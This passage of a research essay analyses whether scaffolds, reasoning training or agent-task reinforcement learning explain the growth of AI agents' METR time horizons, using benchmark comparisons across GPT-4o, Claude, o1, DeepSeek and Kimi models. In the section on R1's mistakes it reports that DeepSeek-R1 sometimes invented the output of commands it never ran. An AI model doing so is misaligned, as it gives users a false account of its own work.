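METR's older measurements come close to holding the scaffold fixed. Kwa and colleagues ran most models, including GPT-4o, in one basic scaffold. METR later measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct, which it describes as very similar to Modular, the simple loop it used in the earlier period. The scaffold therefore seems to have changed little between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, while the time horizon on the original tasks doubled five times.

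When METR replaced the software that runs its evaluations, it measured five models in both the old and new setups. The tasks were the same, but the scaffolds and prompts differed slightly. These are the horizons METR found, in minutes:

| | Old setup | New setup | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +0.4 |
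| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −0.1 |

GPT-4o did worse in the new setup, and the gap between it and Opus 4.5 widened from 5.0 doublings to 5.5. If newer scaffolds explained the growth, GPT-4o should have moved closer to the recent models. Only GPT-4o and o3 had task scores that differed significantly between the setups. METR concludes that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but the effect is small compared with the growth.

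SWE-bench provides a similar comparison. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for different models in the SWE-agent scaffold with added tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% and Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2%. On a METR curve with the typical steepness of 0.6, that improvement would correspond to about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon.

### Large differences between scaffolds

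*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, seems to contradict METR's conclusion. It analyzes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on which Kapoor and colleagues ran many models in more than one scaffold. Most comparisons are between a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for a particular benchmark. In some cases, agents in the specialized scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

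Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the differences in performance. They first predicted the log-odds of accuracy from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

This result is about price-performance, meaning accuracy at a given cost. Stronger models often cost more to run, so holding cost constant removes some of their advantage. METR's horizon doesn't depend on cost, except when an agent runs out of tokens. A scaffold that makes an agent 100 times cheaper without making it more accurate would leave its horizon unchanged.

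*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that the choice of scaffold affected token use more than accuracy. The study ran two models in three open scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, but agents in OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as agents in Goose.

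With Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and passed 48% of tasks, while OpenCode used 1.15 million and passed 50%. The agents took similar numbers of turns, so the difference in tokens probably came from how much text each scaffold sent to the model per turn, and partly from how each scaffold counts tokens. The study had only 50 tasks, so the accuracy differences could be larger than measured. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points.

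Changing the scaffold can change accuracy a great deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026; "harness" is another word for scaffold) reports results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when it moved from SWE-agent to the general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% in the same switch.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) tested scaffolds more directly. Starace was interested in elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A score from a poor scaffold is only a lower bound on the model's ability, which is why Kwa and colleagues treat METR's horizons as lower bounds. Starace ran five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and using other tools. He compared ReAct with a scaffold that plans before acting and another that divides planning,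 acting and rating among three roles.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with three roles. These scores exclude runs that failed because of an error in Anthropic's interface. Counting those runs as wrong answers shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. On these questions, Opus 4.7 depended on its scaffold at least as much as the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on theirs.

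ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so comparing them with ReAct doesn't isolate the effect of the action loop. The other two helped Opus 4.7 about equally, so much of their advantage over ReAct may have come from the tools they shared. A better search tool may matter less for METR's software tasks than for GAIA.

### Do models or scaffolds matter more?

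Several large comparisons of agents found much bigger differences between models than between scaffolds. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model both in a common scaffold and in its developer's own. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as large as the gap between scaffolds. On medical tasks, *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes 58% of the variation in results to the model, 12% to the scaffold, and another 12% to particular combinations of the two.

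*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 code repairs. The scaffold accounted for only 0.3% of the variation between success and failure, and the model for only 2.7%. Almost all the rest came from differences between tasks and between runs. The nine combinations scored between 84% and 98%, which left little room for either to make a difference. One model, Inkling, still ranged from 84.1% to 91.6% across the scaffolds.

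The share of variation attributed to scaffolds depends on which scaffolds and models the researchers include. Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and this wide range increased the share attributed to models. Including a single bad scaffold can similarly increase the share attributed to scaffolds. These percentages therefore can't be compared directly, and none of them measures how much scaffolds contributed to a trend.

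Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have enough data over time to tell whether scaffolds improved. To find out, they would need to run the same model in the best scaffolds of, say, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The leaderboard instead compares scaffolds designed for different purposes, and a specialized scaffold may be better than a general-purpose one without being newer.

### The level of a score and its growth

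The findings fit together better once the level of a score is separated from its growth. Suppose the logarithm of a measured horizon is the sum of a contribution $m$ from the model and a contribution $s$ from the scaffold:

$$\log_2 h = m + s$$

The number of doublings between an early agent and a later one is then

$$(m_{\text{later}} - m_{\text{early}}) + (s_{\text{later}} - s_{\text{early}})$$

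A scaffold that makes every model's horizon four times as long does not change how fast horizons grow if evaluators use it for every model. Scaffolds contribute to the trend only if later models run in better ones.

The reported differences are large enough to matter. The table converts some of them to doublings, again with a steepness of 0.6. The conversion is rough because the differences were measured on tasks other than METR's.

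| Model | Score in the worse scaffold | Score in the better one | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-agent comparison | 12% | 46% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent comparison | 34% | 68% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions | 56% | 84% | 2.4 |
| Inkling, code repairs | 84.1% | 91.6% | 1.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5, command-line tasks | 38% | 46% | 0.5 |

METR used similar simple loops for GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. If it had instead measured GPT-4o in a scaffold as unsuitable as the worst of those described above and Opus 4.5 in one of the best, scaffolds could have produced about half of the six doublings. According to its tracker, METR also chooses a scaffold for each model by testing it on a small set of tasks before the main evaluation. It is therefore less likely that only the older models had very unsuitable scaffolds, though METR did not put equal effort into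 every model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has some of the data over time that Gundlach and colleagues lacked. On SWE-bench, the institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the best available agent. The best scaffolds helped most in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In the report's most recent tests, the gap between the simple loop and the best agent appeared to be closing.

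Better scaffolds therefore seem to have improved the best agents substantially in 2024. However, the gap between the best agents and agents in simple loops later closed, which means that the agents in simple loops were improving faster. If scaffolds were driving the later growth, the gap would have widened. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the gap may instead have closed because SWE-bench scores were approaching their limit, or because developers had not yet built scaffolds suited to the newest models.

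### Did reasoning training make simple scaffolds sufficient?

The sum $m + s$ assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, but it may help reasoning models less because they can do some of the scaffold's work in their chain of thought. Triframe prompts a model for several possible actions and then has it compare them. A reasoning model can list the same options and reject the bad ones before it sends a command to ReAct.

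Older scaffolds could bring gains as large as those from reasoning training. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Davidson and others estimated in 2023 that a scaffold called LATS was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Ho and Berg's central estimate for reasoning training was also about tenfold. If the benefits of the two methods partly overlap, combining them would give less than a hundredfold gain. Waugh's pencil puzzle results only partly fit this overlap. Making one move at a time and checking the board partly made up for a lack of reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6, but not in GPT-5.2.

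If reasoning training replaced elaborate scaffolds, how much it lengthened horizons depends on the scaffold used for the comparison. Suppose a model without reasoning training has a horizon of 10 minutes in ReAct and 20 minutes in a more elaborate scaffold. After the training, it reaches 40 minutes in both. The training added two doublings in ReAct but only one in the elaborate scaffold, which no longer gives any advantage. In METR's trend, which relies largely on simple loops, reasoning training would account for two doublings, although engineers could already have obtained one of them with the elaborate scaffold.

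The closing gap on SWE-bench and Opus 4.5's tie between ReAct and Claude Code fit this account, but Triframe's history does not fit it well. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, a reasoning model that had trouble with tools. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that GPT-5 still does better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct. Reasoning training alone evidently didn't make a simple loop sufficient, so later models may have needed practice with tools too.

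Strong models still depend on their scaffolds. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual office tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of attempts in Claude Code but only 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point across scaffolds. Since Opus 4.8 did worst in a competitor's scaffold, part of the difference may come from how well each scaffold matches the habits the model learned in training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code and adjust the two together, but they have no evidence that it does.

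A direct test would compare the same model before and after reasoning training, in both a simple and an elaborate scaffold. If reasoning training replaces the benefit of the elaborate scaffold, that scaffold should help much less after the training. Turning reasoning on and off in one model would be a cheaper approximation, although the model would keep other habits from its training. Starace had planned to leave reasoning on but turned it off for all five models because the cost was unpredictable. His 28-point gap is therefore Opus 4.7's gain from a different scaffold and tools without its usual reasoning, and the gain might be much smaller with reasoning on.

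## Could training on agent tasks explain the longer horizons?

A scaffold gives a model tools, but the model still has to learn to use them well. It practices during agent-specific training, in which the developer puts it in a working environment, lets it take many actions, checks the result automatically and rewards success. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) describe this process in unusual detail in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*.

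Each of their tasks comes with a copy of a software repository, a user's description of a fault, and tests that fail until someone fixes it. Suppose the user complains that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The agent might search for the code that reads dates, open the file, run the program to reproduce the crash, and edit a line. If the program still crashes, the agent reads the new error message and tries something else. When it submits its work, the training software runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the fix passes and 0 if it doesn't.

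The next step is almost the same as in R1-Zero's training, except that the model makes 10 attempts at each task instead of 16. The update treats each attempt as a whole, so when an attempt succeeds, it also reinforces any pointless commands in it.

Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty when an attempt runs past a set number of commands. If the penalty started at 40 commands and the maximum were 80, an attempt with 60 commands would lose half a point. The penalty depends on the number of commands, not tokens, so the model can still reason at length before each command.

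Developers set the details differently. In *VerlTool* (2025), the agent earns no reward unless it ends its attempt normally and passes every test. Each command is limited to 90 seconds and each attempt to 20 minutes. Attempts that run out of time count as failures, but the training software leaves them out of the update so that the model doesn't learn to avoid a good approach because a server was slow.

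### What the model practises

Training on maths uses the same kind of reward, but a model working on a maths problem gets no new information after it starts, so it can find a mistake only by rereading its own work. An agent gets an error message or a failed test, and has to decide what to look at next. Maths therefore trains a model to draw long chains of inference from the prompt, while agent tasks train it to gather information and respond to it.

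Training on software doesn't always include this practice. Golubev and colleagues explain that one method, SWE-RL, has the model write a complete fix in one go. The method rewards the fix for resembling the official one, according to *One to More, More to One* (2026). A model trained this way learns about repairing code without running any commands.

The data are also harder to produce. A maths problem needs only a question and an answer, but an agent task needs a repository that runs and tests that give the same result every time. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories and kept 7,249. They removed tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results across 50 runs, as well as tasks with unclear descriptions or very large fixes.

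Other public collections include SWE-Gym, with 2,438 tasks, and R2E-Gym, with over 8,000, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026). According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), SWE-smith creates tens of thousands of tasks by inserting bugs into working code. Most of the published work on these collections dates from 2025, so it can't show whether closed laboratories were already training agents this way when horizons began to grow faster in 2024.

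### How much the practice helped

Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model without a separate reasoning phase. In their scaffold, it solved only 11% of SWE-bench Verified, largely because it often wrote badly formed commands. They first trained it to imitate 6,548 of its own successful attempts, which raised its score to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 39%.

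On a METR curve with a steepness of 0.6, the whole improvement would correspond to about 2.7 doublings of the task horizon, of which reinforcement learning contributed about 1.5. That is a large gain for a model that never learned to think at length. This estimate probably overstates the gain on METR's tasks, because the training and test problems were both bugs in Python repositories and because leading models in 2024 had less to gain from learning to format commands.

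The share of problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 31% to 58%. Training therefore did more than make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, although part of this gain could also have come from fixing its badly formed commands.

Training on longer attempts helped much less. Halfway through the reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues doubled the maximum number of commands and let the model read about twice as much text. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, but its scores on two sets of newer problems hardly changed. Those problems may have been too short for longer attempts to help.

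OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b did worse than the trained Qwen model in the same scaffold when given a single attempt, solving 23% of SWE-bench Verified, but it matched Qwen's 58% when each had ten attempts. The single-attempt score may understate its ability, because the scaffold has its own editing command, which gpt-oss may have had little training on.

The experiment by Golubev and colleagues is good evidence that practice on agent tasks can improve an agent without a separate reasoning phase. But they did not test deduction before and after the training, so deduction depth may have improved as well.

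### Deduction and horizon side by side

The table pairs scores on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles with task horizons. Lin and colleagues measured the ZebraLogic scores of the 2024 models and R1. The other scores come from the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, which ran every model with thinking off. The horizons come from METR's original suite because the expanded suite has no results for Chinese models, as louismegatron points out in *louismegatron's shortform*. METR tested the two DeepSeek models on an earlier mix of tasks that gave longer horizons, so their horizons can be compared with each other but not with the rest. A blank means no comparable figure was available.

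| Model | Trained to think at length | Trained on agent tasks | ZebraLogic, % solved | Horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | undisclosed | 31.7 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | no | undisclosed | 36.2 | nearly 30 |
| o1-preview | yes | undisclosed | 71.4 | about 22 |
| o1 | yes | undisclosed | 81.0 | about 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | apparently not | | 33 (earlier tasks) |
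| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | apparently little | 78.7 | 35 (earlier tasks) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | undisclosed | 79.7 (thinking off) | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | undisclosed | 59.3 (thinking off) | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | undisclosed | | 39 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | no | yes | 89.0 | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | yes | yes | | 58 |

ZebraLogic is an imperfect measure of deduction because it tests search as much as depth, but no test of fixed depth covers as many of these models. METR may also have measured the horizons in the two Claude 4 rows with thinking on, so those horizons may not be directly comparable with the ZebraLogic scores beside them.

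Gemini 2.5 Pro has a surprisingly short horizon. The online post *tdko's shortform* reports METR's figure of 39 minutes, compared with about 90 minutes for o3. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on the easier of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof-writing tasks.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet against o1

The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a longer measured horizon than o1-preview, although it solved half as many grid puzzles. o1's horizon was about 2.1 doublings longer than GPT-4o's, and Claude's was 1.7 doublings longer, or roughly 80% of the way to o1. On ZebraLogic, Claude's score was only 9% of the way from GPT-4o's to o1's.

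If task horizons were proportional to deduction scores, Claude's would be 10 or 11 minutes. Its measured horizon is nearly three times that, which is more than the usual factor-of-two error. METR's evaluation of R1 used a somewhat different mix of tasks and produced the same ranking, with the October Claude well above R1 and R1 slightly above o1-preview.

This pair shows that a long horizon, at least up to half an hour, doesn't require deep deduction. It is weaker evidence that practice on agent tasks produced the long horizon, because GPT-4.5 closed about the same share of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 with a larger pretraining run. Better pretraining could have helped Claude too.

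### DeepSeek-V3 against R1

The reverse happened with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model. Deduction improved from V3 to R1, but the horizon barely moved. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts V3's horizon at slightly under 33 minutes and R1's at slightly over 35, a gain of less than a tenth of a doubling, compared with about 1.3 doublings from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

The two models differed far more on deduction, where R1 averaged 44% on LogicTree and V3 averaged 9%. METR points to the same contrast in DeepSeek's own results. R1 beat V3 by 30 points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, which consist of self-contained programming problems, but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified. METR was surprised that the long chains of thought helped so little.

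R1's mistakes help explain why. It sometimes wrote a command inside its chain of thought and made up the output instead of running it. It sometimes issued several commands at once, or none. It was also bad at recovering from mistakes and could fail to debug its own code over several attempts.

This last weakness counts against one version of the common-cause account, in which reasoning training teaches a model to notice and fix its mistakes in every kind of task. R1 had learned to check its work in maths, but apparently not to react to a failed command. METR saw that o1 recovered from mistakes better than GPT-4. If o1 learned to react to failed commands, something in its training besides long reasoning may have taught it to do so.

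V3 had similar trouble. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), it acted like a chatbot, repeated failed actions many times and seemed to have had no training as an agent. METR is inconsistent about how much such training would help. It speculates in the summary that fine-tuning V3 as an agent wouldn't change the results significantly, but later that basic training of this kind could improve its agent skills significantly. For R1, METR makes only the second, more hopeful prediction.

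The tiny gain from V3 to R1 may understate what reasoning training can do for an agent. METR ran both models in the Triframe scaffold, and V3 did markedly worse in a simpler scaffold, so Triframe may have supplied some of the deliberation that R1 learned in training. METR also deleted R1's earlier chains of thought from its context at each step, though this improved R1's results on practice tasks. The usual error in horizon estimates is also large enough that the true gain could be half a doubling or more.

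CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the original R1, run as an agent, solved 25.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while the May 2025 version solved 44.6%. That improvement corresponds to about 1.4 doublings of the horizon. Both versions produce long chains of thought, so having one can't account for the difference, though the newer model may also reason better.

### Kimi K2 with and without long thinking

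Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 as a model for agent work, without a long thinking phase. It first trained K2 to imitate successful attempts at tasks with tools. To produce these attempts, it collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones, then had language models play the users and simulate the tools' responses. Another model judged each attempt against a list of criteria, and Moonshot kept only the attempts that met the criteria. For programming, it used real environments that ran and tested the agent's code.

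Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning on maths, science, logic puzzles such as sudoku, and software bugs from GitHub. Reinforcement learning tends to make answers longer, so Moonshot set a maximum length for each type of task and penalized answers that exceeded it. K2 therefore had outcome-based training on deduction as well as on agent tasks, but the length limits discouraged very long chains of thought.

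That makes K2 less useful as an example of a model trained on agent tasks but not on reasoning. It solved 89% of ZebraLogic's puzzles, more than o1 did. Moonshot calls K2 a non-thinking model but allowed it 8,192 tokens per answer, more than o1-preview had used on an average puzzle, so K2 could reason at length. ZebraLogic's puzzles had been public for about a year, and K2 had been trained on other logic puzzles, so its score may overstate its general deductive ability.

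Moonshot's comparison with other models is more revealing. It uses SWE-bench Verified in two ways. In one, the model writes a single fix without running any tests. In the other, the model works as an agent with a command line and an editor. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with thinking off.

| | ZebraLogic | SWE-bench, single fix | SWE-bench, as an agent | Gain from working as an agent |
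|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 89.0 | 51.8 | 65.8 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 84.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.7 | 50.2 | 72.7 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 72.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 40.8 | 54.6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.7 | 39.4 | 34.4 | −5.0 |

The March version of DeepSeek-V3 was close to K2 on grid puzzles but scored 27 points lower on agent tasks. Claude Opus 4 solved far fewer puzzles than V3 but repaired nearly twice as many software faults. Across all six models, the correlation between the ZebraLogic and agent scores is only about 0.4, and without Qwen3 it is slightly negative. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the two scores don't seem to measure the same ability.

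The last column compares the same weights on the same faults, so differences in programming knowledge largely cancel out. K2, both Claude models and GPT-4.1 did much better when they could run commands and see the results, while V3 hardly benefited and Qwen3 did worse. We would expect this if the first four had been trained on agent tasks and the other two had not. Differences between scaffolds could also explain part of the pattern, since Anthropic ran Claude's agent tests itself and Moonshot's scaffold may have suited K2.

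Moonshot released K2 Thinking in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025), which compares AI models, describes it as the first reasoning model in the K2 family and notes that Moonshot mentions only changes to post-training. So the comparison with K2 probably holds pretraining fixed.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports large gains on hard maths. K2 Thinking scored 94.5% on AIME 2025 without tools, compared with 51.0% for the September version of K2. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, the score rose from 38.8% to 89.4%.

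Agent scores rose too. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that K2 Thinking scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 65.8% for the July version of K2. The score rose from 47.3% to 61.1% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and from 25.0% to 47.1% on Terminal-Bench, though with a newer version of the scaffold. At a steepness of 0.6 log-odds per doubling, these gains correspond to about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 doublings of the horizon. The maths gains were 3 to 11 times as large in log-odds, similar to what Sun and colleagues found when they turned thinking on in other models.

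Even the smallest of these gains is several times R1's gain over V3. Long thinking may help an agent more once it has learned to use tools. But Moonshot built K2 Thinking to reason between tool calls, over as many as 200 to 300 consecutive calls, so Moonshot presumably also trained the model more on agent tasks. The agent comparisons also use the July model as their baseline, so the gains include any improvements Moonshot made by September.

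In its own tests, CAISI got a score of 56.2% for K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, 15 points below Moonshot's. That difference is nearly three times the improvement from K2 to K2 Thinking, so changes in how Moonshot ran the benchmark could account for the entire improvement.

K2 Thinking's horizon suggests that something besides reasoning still limited it as an agent. It scored almost the same as GPT-5 on AIME 2025 (94.5% and 94.6%), but METR measured a horizon of 58 minutes for K2 Thinking and 138 for GPT-5, a difference of about 1.25 doublings. However, METR ran K2 Thinking through another company's servers, which may have lowered its results, and AIME scores near 95% leave little room for GPT-5 to show an advantage.

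Tools can reduce a model's score. In Moonshot AI's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.3% on AIME 2025 without tools but 58.1% with a Python interpreter, while Python raised the September K2's score from 51.0% to 75.2%. Moonshot itself ran the DeepSeek test that used Python, and it doesn't explain the drop. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have thought for less time when tools were available.

### Secret training

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published what they trained o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on, so these models are poor evidence about causes. Anthropic may have used reinforcement learning on code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI may have trained o1 to use tools.

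Whatever training Anthropic used, Claude reached a horizon of nearly 30 minutes without the long reasoning that set o1 apart. If Anthropic trained it on agent tasks, its horizon supports agent-specific training as the explanation. If Anthropic used reinforcement learning on single programming problems, then outcome-based training lengthened the horizon without long chains of thought. If Anthropic did neither, the gain came from pretraining or better data.

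Another possibility is that Anthropic trained Claude on deduction but kept its answers short, as Moonshot did with K2. This seems unlikely because K2 solved 89% of the grid puzzles and Claude only 36%. Reinforcement learning on code fits Claude's scores better.

Less is known about how o1 was trained. If OpenAI also trained it on agent tasks, the increase in horizon from GPT-4o to o1 overstates the effect of reasoning. R1's very small gain over V3 makes that more plausible, since R1 learned long reasoning with apparently little agent training. But o1-preview and o1 struggled with tools in METR's tests, so any such training didn't work very well. R1 may also have gained less than o1 because V3 was already a better agent than GPT-4o.

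Open models only partly solve this problem, because developers often publish a model's weights without its training data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) aimed to build on the methods behind Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and two other open models. All five developers reported that artificial data formed the core of their reinforcement learning for agents, but none released the data or described in detail how they made it. V3 and R1 are a better controlled pair than Claude and o1, but outsiders still can't check exactly what each model was trained on.

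### One method, two kinds of practice

R1 did not pull well ahead of V3, and the October Claude did not trail o1-preview, which suggests that deeper deduction was not the main route to longer horizons. The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that an agent needs both deduction and skill with tools and is limited by whichever is worse. R1 would then have gained little from its deduction because it handled tools badly, and K2 Thinking would have gained more because K2 already handled them well. On this view, reasoning training contributes to longer horizons, but how much depends on the agent practice that comes with it.

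Two separate causes fit the ranking of models better than one. Reasoning training would explain most of the difference in deduction between V3 and R1, and agent practice would explain why K2 repaired software so much better than V3. But the causes overlap, because Moonshot used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm on logic puzzles and software faults, and Golubev and colleagues trained their agent with a close relative of the method behind R1-Zero. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could therefore be a cause of both gains, even if the two kinds of practice mostly improve different skills.

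The effect of omitting reinforcement learning would then depend on which part a laboratory omitted. Omitting all of it would reduce deduction depth and shorten task horizons. A model trained without the agent tasks might resemble R1, which was strong at deduction but prone to inventing the output of commands it never ran. One trained without the maths and logic might resemble the October Claude, which could do half an hour of software work but failed most of the larger grid puzzles.
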